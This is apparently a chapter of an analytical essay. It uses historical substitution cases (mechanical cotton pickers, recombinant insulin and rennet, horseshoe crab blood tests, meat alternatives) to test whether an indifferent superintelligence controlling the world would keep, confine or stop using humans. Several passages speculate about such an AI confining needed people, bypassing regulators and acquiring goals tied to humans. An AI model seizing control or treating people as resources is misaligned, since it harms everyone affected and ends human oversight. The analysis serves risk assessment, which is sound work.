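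By 1944 the Hopson Plantation in Mississippi was picking its whole crop with experimental machines. In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a picker whose moistened, barbed spindles pulled the cotton from the plants. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) finds that the share of the American crop picked by machine reached 10% in 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later. International Harvester had estimated in 1947 that the total market was 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold over 24,000 in the United States.

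Growers in different regions switched to machines roughly in the order one would expect from their costs. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, estimate that in 1949 harvesting cost Western growers 6.9 cents a pound by machine and 13.1 cents by hand. In the Southeast it cost 11.1 cents by machine and 10.7 cents by hand, and machines did not become reliably cheaper there until 1961. The share of cotton harvested by machine passed 10% in the West in 1951 and in the Southeast in 1960.

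Planters around the lower Mississippi mechanized more slowly than costs alone would suggest. Machines were already cheaper there in 1949, but mechanization did not pass 10% until 1953 and took another fourteen years to reach 90%. Some planters preferred not to dismiss their workers, and brought in machines as people left. Weeds, which grew thickly in the humid South, also slowed the change. Tractors could plow and pickers could harvest, but until the late 1950s people with hoes still did the best job of thinning and weeding. As with the gin, a machine for one task left planters dependent on people for another. Chemical weedkillers eventually removed that dependence.

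Most of the people the mechanical picker displaced were legally free, though many were poor and lived under segregation. Many were sharecroppers, who farmed part of a landowner's property for a share of the crop. In the ten leading cotton states, the number of sharecroppers and other tenants fell from 807,000 in 1950 to 113,000 in 1970. Mae Bertha Carter, who lived on one such farm when the machines came, recalled, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

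Economists disagree about how many pickers lost their work and how many left for something better. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21% to machines. Grove and Heinicke later reached the opposite conclusion, using better cost data and counting government programs that paid or required farmers to plant less cotton. The rate for picking fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, which favors their view, because planters should have had to raise pay if factories had mainly been drawing workers away. The picker reduced field workers' value to planters, which the gin had increased.

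The switch to the mechanical picker may have had the kind of political effects the optimists expect. Grove and Heinicke cite the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, who argue that Southern landowners stopped blocking federal welfare programs only once machines had ended their need for cheap field labor, because they no longer gained by keeping workers dependent on them. Workers who left also had legal freedom and, in many cases, the prospect of a job in a Northern city, neither of which came from the picker.

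Landowners behaved much as the argument from cheaper substitutes predicts, but only after machines and chemicals had covered all the work. Premise 2 likewise requires substitutes for every task. If an AI had machines for ninety-nine of a hundred tasks and needed people for the last, those people could be worth more to it than before it built the machines, and an indifferent AI would have more reason to confine them. We can't infer from cotton whether any such task would remain for a superintelligence. Planters waited more than 150 years after the gin for a picker they could buy, largely because human inventors found the problem so hard.

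## Insulin, rennet and horseshoe crab blood

People who buy insulin want a single molecule, cheesemakers want an enzyme that curdles milk, and drug companies that use horseshoe crab blood want a test result. None of these buyers needs an animal, whereas some people who eat meat care that it came from one. Cotton planters and grain farmers needed many kinds of work, so a machine that did one kind left them dependent on people or horses for the rest. The argument from cheaper substitutes should therefore work best for insulin, rennet and horseshoe crab blood, and the dates show how long each substitute, once it existed, took to replace the animal product.

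### Insulin

Insulin is the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood. Doctors in Toronto first treated a diabetic patient with an extract of animal pancreas in 1922, and the American drug company Eli Lilly was soon producing insulin in bulk from glands bought from slaughterhouses. A pound of insulin took about 8,000 pounds of pancreas from some 23,500 animals. At that yield, a patient injecting 40 units a day used the glands of 25 to 30 animals a year.

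Pig insulin differs from human insulin in one of its 51 amino acids, and cattle insulin differs in three. Both worked, though some patients had allergic reactions. In the 1970s, Lilly worried that demand would exceed the supply of glands, which depended on how much meat people ate.

In 1978 scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech and the City of Hope medical center in California built genes for the two chains of human insulin. They put each gene into separate *E. coli* bacteria, collected the chains and joined them. In 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product, which Lilly sold as Humulin. The Danish company Novo at first converted pig insulin into human insulin by swapping the one amino acid that differs, then moved to engineered yeast later in the 1980s.

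Lilly at first charged more for Humulin than for animal insulin, and its medical advantage was small. Bernd Richter and Gudrun Neises later reviewed 45 trials for the Cochrane Collaboration and found no clinically important difference between human and animal insulin. Yet human insulin had most of the market in rich countries within about a decade. A handful of manufacturers supplied nearly all the world's insulin, and with fermentation they no longer depended on slaughterhouses. Lilly stopped making beef insulin for American patients in 1998 and pork insulin around 2006. Some patients campaigned to keep animal insulin because they felt that human insulin gave them less warning of low blood sugar.

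### Rennet

Rennet is an extract from the fourth stomach of unweaned calves. Its main enzyme, chymosin, cuts a protein that keeps the casein particles in milk apart, so they clump into curd. By the 1960s cheese production was growing faster than the supply of calf stomachs. Enzymes from molds made up part of the shortage, but they cut milk proteins less precisely, which wasted some milk and could make aged cheese bitter.

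The drug company Pfizer put the calf's chymosin gene into *E. coli*, and in March 1990 the FDA accepted the resulting enzyme for use in food. Competitors soon made chymosin in yeast and in a mold. It was the same molecule that calves produce. It cost roughly half as much as calf rennet and lacked the other stomach enzymes that made calf rennet vary from batch to batch. Cheesemakers could use it with the same milk and vats.

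By 1999, about 60% of American hard cheese was made with fermented chymosin. Its estimated share of commercial cheese in the United States and Britain was 80 to 90% in 2008, and recent estimates are similar. Mold enzymes account for much of the remainder, and some traditional cheeses still use calf rennet. The official rules for Parmigiano Reggiano require calf rennet, so even an identical enzyme made without calves would not qualify.

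### Animals that the substitutes did not free

Neither substitute spared many animals. Farmers raised pigs and cattle for meat and would have slaughtered them whether or not Lilly bought the pancreases. Farmers were also already killing the calves whose stomachs were used for rennet. Many were surplus males from dairy herds, since a cow must calve to give milk.

In the substitution condition, V − U ≥ W, V is the value of everything the animal yields. Suppose a pig earns a farmer $20 more than the best other use of its feed and space, and 50 cents of that comes from its pancreas. If the pancreas becomes worthless, the pig still earns $19.50 more, so the farmer keeps raising pigs. Only a farmer whose margin over the best alternative was already less than 50 cents would stop.

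The argument that machines would make farming humans pointless is also harder to make when a person has several uses. Suppose a person's upkeep and the value of the best other use of the same resources add up to 10, and an AI has three uses for the person worth 4 each. No single use would justify keeping the person, but all three together would, at least until the AI found a substitute for one of them. So it is not quite enough to show that humans are not worth keeping for labor, and then separately that they are not worth keeping for study. The argument has to show that they are not worth keeping for all their uses combined, although each inexpensive substitute lowers that combined value.

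### A test that runs on blood

Most of the horseshoe crabs that companies bleed are caught for their blood, not obtained as by-products of another industry. Drug companies use the blood to check injectable products for endotoxins, fragments of the outer membrane of certain bacteria. Heat can kill the bacteria and leave the endotoxins intact, so even a sterile injection can cause fever or fatal shock. Insulin needs this test, so many of its makers still rely on crab blood even though they no longer need pigs to produce it.

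The crab test was itself a substitute for testing on rabbits. *Saving the horseshoe crab* (Maloney, Phelan and Simmons, 2018) reports that drug companies killed hundreds of thousands of rabbits a year testing for endotoxins from the 1940s to the 1970s. The crab test spared the rabbits but used another animal, and scientists still debate whether horseshoe crabs can suffer.

Horseshoe crab blood clots on contact with endotoxin. To make the test reagent, limulus amebocyte lysate (LAL), manufacturers drain up to a third of a live crab's blood, separate out the blood cells and burst them in water. A technician mixes the lysate with a sample. Any endotoxin activates a protein called factor C, which activates factor B, which activates an enzyme that turns a dissolved protein into gel. The technician then looks for a clot, or measures a change in color or cloudiness.

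Factor C is the part of the blood that detects endotoxin, so a test needs only factor C and a way to signal that it has reacted. Scientists at the National University of Singapore cloned its gene in 1997, which let laboratories make the protein without crabs. In the resulting test, activated factor C cuts a molecule that then glows, and the increase in light shows how much endotoxin is present. This recombinant factor C went on sale in 2003. A newer product, recombinant cascade reagent, also reproduces the rest of the chain of clotting enzymes.

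Maloney and colleagues reviewed ten studies and concluded that recombinant factor C detects endotoxin at least as well as LAL. Two of them work for Revive & Restore, a conservation group that campaigns for the switch, but drug companies ran some of the studies, including one that compared the reagents in 21 laboratories. The recombinant test also gives fewer false alarms because, unlike LAL, it does not react to glucans, which are sugars found in fungi and in the cellulose of some filters.

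That same reaction makes LAL useful for diagnosing dangerous fungal infections. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which manages the fishery, reports in its *Horseshoe Crab Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that no synthetic replacement exists for this use. Some demand for crab blood would therefore remain even if all drug testing switched to synthetic substitutes.

### More crabs bled, not fewer

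Companies bled more than twice as many horseshoe crabs in 2024, 21 years after recombinant factor C went on sale, as they did in 2010. ASMFC's *Review of the Interstate Fishery Management Plan* (2025), which counts crabs caught solely for their blood, gives totals of 412,781 for 2010, 444,115 for 2017, 1,038,673 for 2023 and 1,008,943 for 2024, the latest year available in August 2026. The commission estimates that capture and bleeding killed 184,693 crabs in 2024. It assumes that 15% of bled crabs die after release, but the rate ranged from 8.3 to 29.8% in the experiments cited in Gorman's *Atlantic Horseshoe Crabs and Endotoxin Testing* (2020).

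These figures don't show how many tests have moved to the substitute, because the number of tests has been growing. New diabetes and weight-loss injections need testing, as did the Covid vaccines. Some companies have also switched from one crab species to another. *Protecting Horseshoe Crabs and Ensuring Responsible Pharmaceutical Practices*, by the drug industry group PSCI, found that 90% of the group's members had stopped using lysate from an endangered Asian species, which raised demand for American crabs as well as for synthetics.

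Companies that bleed crabs also "rent" some from the bait trade and return them to be cut up as bait for eel and whelk. A substitute for the blood would change nothing for those crabs, as for Lilly's pigs. The lysate maker Charles River Laboratories argues that replacing LAL could harm crabs, because they would lose the legal protection that comes with their medical value and fishermen would take more for bait. Gorman notes that the bait trade already has strict quotas, but fishermen landed 550,908 crabs for bait in 2024, a little over half of what state quotas allowed, so they could take many more without breaking the rules. Whether they would depends mostly on demand for bait, which has fallen since the 1990s.

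New York has passed a law phasing out the use of horseshoe crabs for both bait and bleeding by 2029. In Massachusetts, Mass Audubon (2026) backed a proposal to cut the yearly bait quota from 140,000 crabs to 100,000 and raise the bleeding quota from 200,000 to 280,000, which would make the companies that bleed crabs less reliant on those caught for bait.

### Why a working substitute spread slowly

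A company that already has an approved test pays something to change it. If k is that one-time cost, spread over the years it expects to use the new test, the company keeps using crabs while

V − U ≥ W − k

If both tests are equally good and cost the same, V − U equals W, and any k above zero is enough to keep the crab test in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 1,000 tests a year on an old drug. Switching would save 50 cents a test but require $20,000 of experiments and paperwork first, which would take 40 years to earn back. For a new drug, the company has to set up a test anyway, so k is close to zero and a small saving can be enough for it to choose the crab-free test.

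Much of k comes from regulation. Each major market has a pharmacopoeia, a book of official standards and test methods for medicines. A company using a method from the book has to verify that it works for a particular product, while a method from outside the book needs fuller validation. The FDA accepted recombinant factor C as an alternative in 2012 but required the fuller validation. The European Pharmacopoeia gave the method its own chapter in July 2020, and Japan's included it as general information from April 2021, according to *Outstanding Contributions of LAL Technology to Pharmaceutical and Medical Science*.

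The US Pharmacopeia (USP) took longer. It proposed a chapter in 2020, but in September 2022 it dismissed the entire expert committee evaluating the alternatives, saying that its members could not work together productively (USP, 2022). USP's *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption* (2024) announced Chapter 86, which covers both kinds of recombinant reagent and became official in May 2025.

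Chapter 86 lowers the cost of switching, but companies must still run experiments to confirm that the method suits each product, as FDA pointed out when it revised its guidance in March 2026. The revision removed some references to LAL to accommodate recombinant reagents. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal testing, objected in *FDA Endotoxin Testing Update Falls Short for Nonanimal Methods* (2026) that companies still had no clear route for changing the test on an existing drug. FDA then approved a plan that lets one manufacturer make the change across several biological products, according to an announcement covered in early September by RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory specialists. Regulators from Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland reviewed the plan at the same time.

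People in the industry disagree about how much time and money validation takes. Two of the three drug company scientists Gorman interviewed worried about both. Another interviewee from the sector said the work takes two days instead of one, and accused rival suppliers of exaggerating it. Both views could be right, since two days is little for one drug but adds up for a company that sells many drugs in dozens of countries.

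Regulation can't be the whole explanation, though. Revive & Restore's *The Sustainability Scorecard for Endotoxin Testing* estimates that about 80% of the LAL used in large-scale drug manufacturing goes to testing water. Maloney and colleagues say most manufacturers can change that test without a burdensome approval process, but most did not. Until 2018 a patent left them with a single supplier, which made them reluctant to depend on the new reagent. After that, they still had little to gain because prices were similar, and a scientist who approved the change would share the blame if a contaminated drug got through. One of Gorman's interviewees was sure the substitute was fine but wanted to see more data.

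Lilly shows that a company could move much faster. It began converting in 2016 and won approval for its first medicine with a recombinant test in 2018, according to Revive & Restore's *Eli Lilly and Company Sets the Gold Standard for Sustainable Endotoxin Testing* (2025). At least eight more approvals followed. By May 2025, nine companies were making the switch, according to a survey of the world's 50 largest drug companies described in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Scorecard Highlights Pharma Companies Ending Use of Horseshoe Crab Blood* (2025). Nine is a minimum, because companies that didn't answer may also have begun. By August 2026, all four FDA-licensed American makers of LAL were also selling a recombinant product, so they had less reason to resist the change.

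### Comparing the lags

| Product | Substitute on sale | How far it got | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1982 | Most of the market in rich countries in about a decade; the whole US market by about 2006 | A few manufacturers chose to switch |
| Rennet | 1990 | About 60% of US hard cheese by 1999; 80–90% of US and British cheese by 2008 | Lower price, same equipment |
| Crab blood | 2003 | At least nine large drug companies switching by 2025 | Little saving, new checks for each drug |

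A lower price helped chymosin replace animal rennet but wasn't necessary for human insulin, whose makers had their own reasons to switch. Substitution has lagged for the horseshoe crab test because the companies that would have to do the work of switching gain the least from it. All three uses can be described completely without naming the animal, and in two of them substitutes almost entirely replaced the animal product over one or two decades. The third may follow now that pharmacopoeias recognize the substitute, but there is no sign of this yet in the number of crabs bled.

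A superintelligence with effective control of the world would face few of these delays. It would not need a regulator's approval in each country, a license for a patent or the consent of a cautious laboratory manager. If several AIs shared control, or people still had some power over them, such delays could persist.

A superintelligence would still have to invent the substitutes, which took people longer than adopting them. Sixty years passed between the first insulin injection and Humulin, and about thirty between the crab test and recombinant factor C. A superintelligence could presumably do such work much faster, but building the equipment would still take time. So would testing, because reasoning alone may not reveal whether a new method works under every condition that matters. It could run the tests once for everyone, whereas drug companies repeat them for each product. Checking that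 one molecule matches another is also simpler than replacing a laboratory animal, which researchers often use because they don't know how a body will react.

An indifferent AI could have reason to keep using people while it built and tested a substitute, perhaps as a backup, if a mistake would lose it more resources than keeping them would use. The three histories don't show how long that would last, because most of the delay they record came from human institutions.

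## Meat and its substitutes

Insulin makers and cheesemakers could stop using pancreases and calf stomachs because they wanted a molecule, and the same molecule from microbes worked just as well. According to Premise 1 of the argument from cheaper substitutes, meat is similar, and people farm animals because no cheaper source gives them the same product. Whether that is true depends on what counts as the same product.

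A substitute for meat can't just mean another source of protein. The comparison below uses standard protein contents and round prices close to what American supermarkets charge, not survey averages.

| Food | Assumed price | Protein it contains | Cost of 100 g of protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dried soybeans | $2.00 a pound | 165 g | $1.20 |
| Dried lentils | $2.00 a pound | 112 g | $1.80 |
| Chicken breast | $4.00 a pound | 102 g | $3.90 |
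| Eggs | $3.00 a dozen | 75 g | $4.00 |
| Ground beef | $6.50 a pound | 78 g | $8.30 |

The order would stay the same even if these prices changed a fair amount. Lentils would have to cost $4.40 a pound before their protein cost as much as the chicken's. The body uses lentil protein less fully than meat protein, but even if a third of it were wasted, 100 usable grams would cost about $2.70.

So if people kept hens and cattle only for protein, premise 1 would already be false. But nobody yet sells a cheaper source of the other things people want from meat, such as its taste, texture and the way it cooks. Some people may also want their meat to have come from an animal, which no substitute can offer.

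### Burgers at equal prices

Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023), a review by Jacob Peacock, concludes that a plant-based product that matched meat on price, taste and convenience would probably not take most of the market among today's consumers. Many people who promote meat substitutes have assumed that it would.

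Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people imagine choosing a burger from a menu. The researchers vary the prices and estimate what people would choose if all the burgers cost the same. Van Loo and colleagues offered Americans a beef burger, two plant-based ones and one labeled "lab-grown". About 19% would have picked one of the three alternatives. The figure rose to 27% when the researchers explained how each burger was made and said that the plant-based patty mimicked the taste of meat. In a similar American study, 22% chose a Beyond Meat burger over beef. In Sweden only 11% of hamburger eaters chose a plant-based burger, although the researchers had told them it was very like meat in texture, color and taste.

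In a survey of 27,000 meat eaters in 27 countries, a higher share, 41%, preferred the plant-based product when asked to assume equal taste, nutrition and cost. In Vietnam, 66% did. Peacock thinks several features of the survey inflated the result, including an earlier mention of the environment and the lack of a "neither" option. The survey's figure for Sweden was 45%, four times what the menu experiment found.

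These experiments can't show why people chose beef, because people may not have believed that the burgers were identical in taste and price. Anyone who did believe it would have had no reason to favor beef unless they cared that it came from a cow. When a researcher named Slade told Canadians that all the burgers on his menu tasted the same, 70% still chose beef and 25% the plant-based burger. Only 8% believed him about the taste, so some of the 70% may have chosen beef in case the other burgers tasted worse.

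Taste tests don't quite settle the question either, because a label can change how people rate what they eat. Sogari and colleagues had 175 Americans taste four burgers and told only some of them which was which. Those who knew ranked the Beyond burger last and the others ranked it third, but both groups ranked the Impossible Burger first. In a French test of sausages, seeing the packaging shifted people's ratings in favor of the plant-based one, though they still clearly preferred the meat. The labels didn't hurt every substitute, as they should have if eaters simply disliked anything that wasn't from an animal.

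### A dining hall in Los Angeles

Restaurant sales show what people actually order. Plant-based hot dogs made up about 8% of Ikea's hot dog sales worldwide in 2019 and cost no more than the meat ones. The Impossible Burger reached about 15% of burger sales at a sample of Burger Kings and 20% at the chain Umami Burger. These shares overstate how much meat the products replaced, because some buyers would otherwise have ordered a salad or gone elsewhere. Burger King's beef burger sales had not fallen.

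The best attempt to measure how far substitutes replace meat was at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Malan and colleagues added Impossible ground beef to one dining hall's menu. Nearly all the students had prepaid for the term, so every dish cost them the same, and staff prepared all the food. At the burrito counter, 26% of students chose the Impossible burrito, 7% the vegetable one and 67% the steak. But vegetable burritos had made up 15% of orders before the Impossible burrito was added, so it replaced about half of them as well as some of the steak burritos.

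Impossible ground beef reached 11.4% of all main dishes in that hall, while beef's share fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Beef's share also changed slightly at two other dining halls that hadn't added the product. Relative to the change at those halls, beef's share at the first hall fell by 3.2 points.

Even that may be too high. The hall with the new dish served about 16,500 more meals than before, and the other two together served about 21,000 fewer. Students who liked the idea of plant-based beef may have come to try it, while some beef eaters may have moved to the other halls. When Peacock pooled all three halls to get around this problem, beef's share had fallen by 0.3 percentage points and that of other vegetarian dishes by 2.6. The trial also ran alongside a campaign about the climate effects of food, which should have helped the substitute. On the other hand, the Impossible burrito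 contained plant-based ground beef and the beef burrito contained cubed steak, so the dishes differed in more than the source of the meat.

Bry-Chevalier (2025), in *Cultivating doubt*, makes the related argument that meat grown from cells would mostly compete with other meat alternatives, not with meat itself. The fall in vegetable burritos is what we would expect if the same were true of plant-based beef.

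### Sales and price gaps in 2025

A peer-reviewed version of the review appeared in the journal *Appetite* in January 2026, and Peacock reports that its overall conclusion is the same. Recent American sales are consistent with that conclusion. According to the Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* on plant-based foods, American stores sold $1 billion of plant-based meat and seafood in 2025, just under 1% of all retail meat sales. Sales fell 10% in dollars and 11% in packages from the year before. The institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to animal products, has no motive to exaggerate the decline. About 11% of households bought plant-based meat or seafood. Of those, 96% also bought ordinary meat, taking home 80 packages of it in the year compared with 12 of the plant-based kind.

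Plant-based beef cost 14% more than ordinary beef in 2024 and 8% more in 2025, mainly because ordinary beef had become more expensive. If price had been holding buyers back, one might have expected sales to rise.

Price and availability complicate this test, though. The 11% fall covers every kind of plant-based meat and seafood, and most plant-based categories still cost two to four times as much as the animal product. The products have also become harder to find, as stores have been moving them from the refrigerated section, where shoppers can compare them with meat, to the freezer. At the big restaurant chains that serve meat, only about 14% of locations offered a plant-based version in November 2025.

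Sales trends elsewhere are mixed. Worldwide, sales of plant-based meat and seafood rose 3% by volume in 2025. The trade publication Just Food reports that plant-based meat volumes fell 10.7% in the Netherlands and 9.4% in Britain. Dairy News 7x7 reports that overall volumes of plant-based foods grew in France, Germany, Italy and Spain as the price gap with animal products narrowed.

Plant-based milk has taken a larger share of its market than plant-based meat. It makes up 13% of American retail milk sales, and the volume sold to cafés, canteens and restaurants rose 14% in 2025, after some large chains stopped charging extra for it. The Good Food Institute thinks dropping the surcharge probably contributed. Oat milk may do everything a customer wants from milk in a latte. If so, price begins to matter once a substitute is good enough for the purpose, as we would expect from premise 1.

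Few meat substitutes are at that point. *Taste of the Industry 2025 (NECTAR)* summarizes blind tastings by 2,684 Americans who eat meat. Some products reached parity, meaning that at least half the tasters rated the product the same as the meat or better, so up to half could still have rated it worse.

### Cheaper is a different test from equal

Premise 1 is about a *cheaper* substitute, but nearly all of this evidence concerns substitutes that cost at least as much as meat. A person who slightly prefers beef will choose it at equal prices but might switch to a substitute to save two dollars.

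Economists measure this with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in sales of one good when the price of another rises by 1%. It is positive for substitutes. Peacock found two such studies of plant-based meat in American grocery stores. Zhao and colleagues estimated −0.003 for beef and 0.008 for chicken, which would mean that cheaper plant-based meat slightly raises beef sales and lowers chicken sales. Tonsor and Bina got the opposite signs, 0.01 for beef and −0.04 for chicken, though their beef figure was too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.01, halving the price of plant-based meat would reduce beef sales by about half a percent.

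Much of that result follows from the small market share of plant-based products, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that price hardly matters. Even if a price cut doubled their sales and every extra package replaced a package of meat, meat sales would fall by only about 1%. Elasticities measured in so small a market can't show what would happen if a convincing copy sold for half the price of chicken.

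Margarine has been a cheaper substitute for butter for well over a century, a longer trial than the burgers have had, and people still buy plenty of butter. Peacock suggests that buyers may see a product as inferior because its price is low. But margarine also tastes different from butter, so the same two explanations are possible here as for the burgers.

### Why cultivated meat is expensive

Cultivated meat is animal tissue grown from cells in a tank. It would suit someone who insists on real meat but doesn't mind whether it grew in an animal. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost about $300,000, according to *Meating the moment*. Costs have since fallen greatly, but nobody sells cultivated meat for less than farmed meat.

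Producers put the cells in a growth medium, a liquid containing sugars, amino acids, vitamins, salts and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. An animal makes its own growth factors, but producers have to buy them. *Exploring cost reduction strategies for serum free media development* shows that growth factors and similar proteins account for most of the medium's cost in small laboratory batches.

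The tank, or bioreactor, has to be sterile. An animal cell takes about a day to divide, while many bacteria take less than an hour, so a single bacterium could overrun a batch within days. An animal's immune system fights off bacteria, but a factory needs expensive equipment to keep them out.

The other difficulty is cell density. In *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, Humbird (2021) explains that animal cells grow slowly, use their food inefficiently and are harmed by their own waste as it builds up. The forces in a stirred tank can also damage them. These problems limit both the size of the tank and how much meat each liter can hold.

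A simple formula shows how the parts combine. If a liter of medium yields d grams of cells and costs m dollars, and the plant and its running costs come to F dollars per kilogram, then a kilogram of cells costs

(1,000 / d) × m + F

Optimistic analyses assume 20 to 50 grams per liter, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026), from a May meeting of cost analysts and producers. The company Believer Meats has demonstrated a medium at $0.63 a liter. Several companies announced media at $0.20 a liter or less in 2025, according to the cultivated-meat volume of the Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026). For F, the cost model *Cultivated meat* uses a central figure of $9.90 and a range of $6 to $15.

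| Cells per liter | Medium, per liter | Medium cost per kg | Total cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | $0.63 | $31.50 | $41.40 |
| 50 g | $0.63 | $12.60 | $22.50 |
| 50 g | $0.20 | $4.00 | $13.90 |

The totals are rough because a denser culture also produces more meat from the same tank, which lowers F. In the model, ordinary meat costs $12 a kilogram and the steps between tank and shop cost $5, so cells would have to cost about $7 to compete. With F at $9.90, they would miss that target even if the medium were free, so the plant has to become cheaper too.

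Full analyses differ even more widely than the rows of that table. Humbird projected $37 a kilogram for one kind of reactor and $51 for another, and concluded that the product would probably be too expensive to sell as food. In the same year the consultancy CE Delft and the Good Food Institute projected $149, but lowered this to $5.66 by assuming improvements that *Entomoculture* calls rather optimistic. In 2024 Pasitka and colleagues, who were affiliated with Believer Meats, arrived at $6.20 a pound, or about $13.70 a kilogram. That figure is for a blend of cells and plants, so it isn't directly comparable with Humbird's.

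Believer Meats closed in December 2025, though The Unjournal points out that a company can run out of money even when its cost estimates are sound. The workshop's participants also made one correction in the optimists' favor, because suppliers' quotes suggested that Humbird had overestimated the price of amino acids by a factor of two to ten. But when the organizers asked what a kilogram of cultivated chicken cells would cost to produce in 2036, answers ranged from $1 to $100. Elliot Swartz of the Good Food Institute said $25, and Stefano Lattanzi, who runs an Italian cultivated meat company, said $100.

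Production of cultivated meat is growing from a very small base. The Australian company Vow now produces at a scale of 20,000 liters, close to that of the largest drug makers, and sells its quail as foie gras. Investment in cultivated meat fell from $144 million in 2024 to $74 million in 2025.

The cost might eventually fall below that of chicken, because chickens turn only part of the protein they eat into meat. In a discussion under *Cultivating hope*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author estimates that a chicken eats about 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it weighs. At 20% protein, that feed contains 400 grams of protein, while the edible part of the kilogram of chicken contains about 130 grams. The bird uses the rest to run its body and to grow feathers, bones and organs that few people eat. A process that turned nearly all the feed protein into meat would need only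 a third as much, so the author suggests a minimum cost of around a third of chicken's. This estimate includes ingredients but not the factory.

### Bans and labeling laws

Some governments have restricted substitutes that are still more expensive than meat. Italy banned the production of cultivated meat in 2023, which directly affected Lattanzi's company. Several American states, including Alabama, Florida and Montana, have passed their own bans. In March 2026 European Union policymakers agreed to forbid the word "meat" and 31 related terms on plant-based and cultivated products.

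Similar laws once protected butter from margarine. With the support of dairy farmers, Congress put a special tax on margarine in 1886 that lasted until 1950. Many states also made it illegal to color margarine yellow.

Such laws complicate premise 1 because they can keep farming going even after a cheaper substitute exists. A ban removes the substitute from shops, and a labeling law makes it harder for shoppers to see what it replaces. Nobody yet makes cultivated meat that is cheaper than farmed meat, so no ban has kept a cheaper product off the market. But the bans show that a substitute can meet political resistance before it takes many sales from farmers.

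In Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) expect these barriers to matter more as the technical ones fall. If AI tools help the research as much as they might, the remaining obstacles will mostly be institutions and consumers. They look only five years ahead, because AI might transform the whole economy after that. A commenter on *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a forum post about human-level AI, replies that regulators and political opposition would be no obstacle to a superintelligence. That is probably right if the superintelligence is in charge and wants cultivated meat to be sold, but overcoming those obstacles would not by itself change what people want to eat.

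### A good enough copy, or the original

This evidence may mean that people want what meat does for them, and nobody has yet copied it well enough at a low enough price. Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute, commenting under *Cultivating hope*, suspects that many people would be relieved to stop taking part in something they already dislike, and points out that American state ballot measures to protect farm animals pass by wide margins. If he is right, premise 1 holds. A copy that was as good and much cheaper would displace chicken farming as fermentation displaced calf rennet, and the remaining farms would have to raise their prices as they lost economies of scale.

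The other reading is that many people want the animal product itself. Someone can want a thing for its function, or want the original, which must have the right history. A forged painting may look exactly like the real one and still be worth very little. With meat, someone might take a halfway position and insist on real animal cells without caring whether they grew in an animal. Cultivated meat would satisfy that person, but a soy burger would not.

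*Cultivating hope* presents a model in which users can set a value for each kind of attachment. It argues that people are much less likely to value meat for coming from an animal, since they would have to value killing one. But people can value the origin without valuing the killing. They may be loyal to a farming tradition, or think of food from a field as natural, and put up with the slaughter as part of it.

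People's attachment to real meat also varies in strength, so the menu experiments can't show which of the two readings is right. Suppose the extra amount people would pay for meat from an animal varies evenly across the population from nothing to $10 a kilogram. At equal prices, nearly everyone buys the animal product. If a perfect copy costs $5 a kilogram less, half of them switch, and if it costs $10 less, they all do. The same people would look devoted to real meat in one experiment and indifferent to it in another. Only people who would refuse the copy at any price would keep farming going indefinitely.

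If there are many such people, premise 1 becomes trivially true. If "the same product" has to come from an animal, no substitute can provide it at any price. The premise would then no longer explain away the factory-farming precedent, because it would no longer show that owners stop using animals once they have an alternative.

### Ending farming without a change of values

In *The moral limitations of in vitro meat*, Levinstein and Sandberg consider what would happen if cultivated meat replaced farmed meat. It could empty factory farms by being cheaper and safer, even if nobody cared more about chickens. Levinstein and Sandberg would welcome this as a vast improvement. But farmers would then have no reason to raise chickens, pigs and cows, and the animals would nearly disappear. Levinstein and Sandberg would prefer humane farming if it could give animals lives worth living, even though it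 ends in slaughter.

They test the view on people. They agree that farming humans who lived happily for a few decades before being killed would be terrible, and that it would be better never to create them. They add that humanity has other ways to sustain its numbers, whereas livestock do not. If the only options were near extinction and a large population of fairly happy humans whom someone eventually killed, they think near extinction would be worse. An indifferent AI would be unlikely to give the humans it farmed happy lives. Still, the comparison shows why those being used do not always benefit when their owner stops using them.

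A cheap substitute for meat might change people's values after they adopt it. *Cultivating hope* predicts that it will, because people who no longer depend on farmed meat would find it harder to justify. That could well happen, since most people already feel some sympathy for animals but set it aside when they eat meat. An AI that had no sympathy for humans would have none to recover when it stopped using them.

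Other writers on animal welfare argue that farmed animals may persist far into the future, perhaps in greater numbers than now. Better technology also makes farming more efficient, so substitutes have to compete with a falling price. And as people grow richer, they can more easily pay extra for animal products. The same wealth would make it easy to treat the animals better, but people have been slow to do even that. Eggs account for roughly 0.1% of world output, and cage-free eggs cost perhaps 20 to 40% more to produce. Making all eggs cage-free would therefore cost roughly 0.02 to 0.04% of world output, yet after two decades of campaigns many hens in rich countries still live in cages.

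### What an AI might be attached to

An AI would not have grown up eating meat, and it would not need a farm lobby's support to stay in power. If habit, distrust and politics keep people from switching to a cheaper substitute, farming could continue for decades after one appears, but that would be weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Premise 1 would then be false of people, but the argument could still hold, because it requires only an owner that chooses the cheaper means.

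Attachment to an original is harder to dismiss as a human quirk. It requires only a goal that refers to where something came from, not a palate, and an AI trained on human writing and judgments could acquire such a goal. Training might not determine which goal the AI ends up with, because as long as real people are the source of everything it learns to seek, a goal of getting it from people and a goal of getting it from anywhere would produce the same behavior. The behavior would differ only once the AI could make a convincing copy. It would then still need humans if it had the first goal, but otherwise it would replace them with whatever took the fewest resources.

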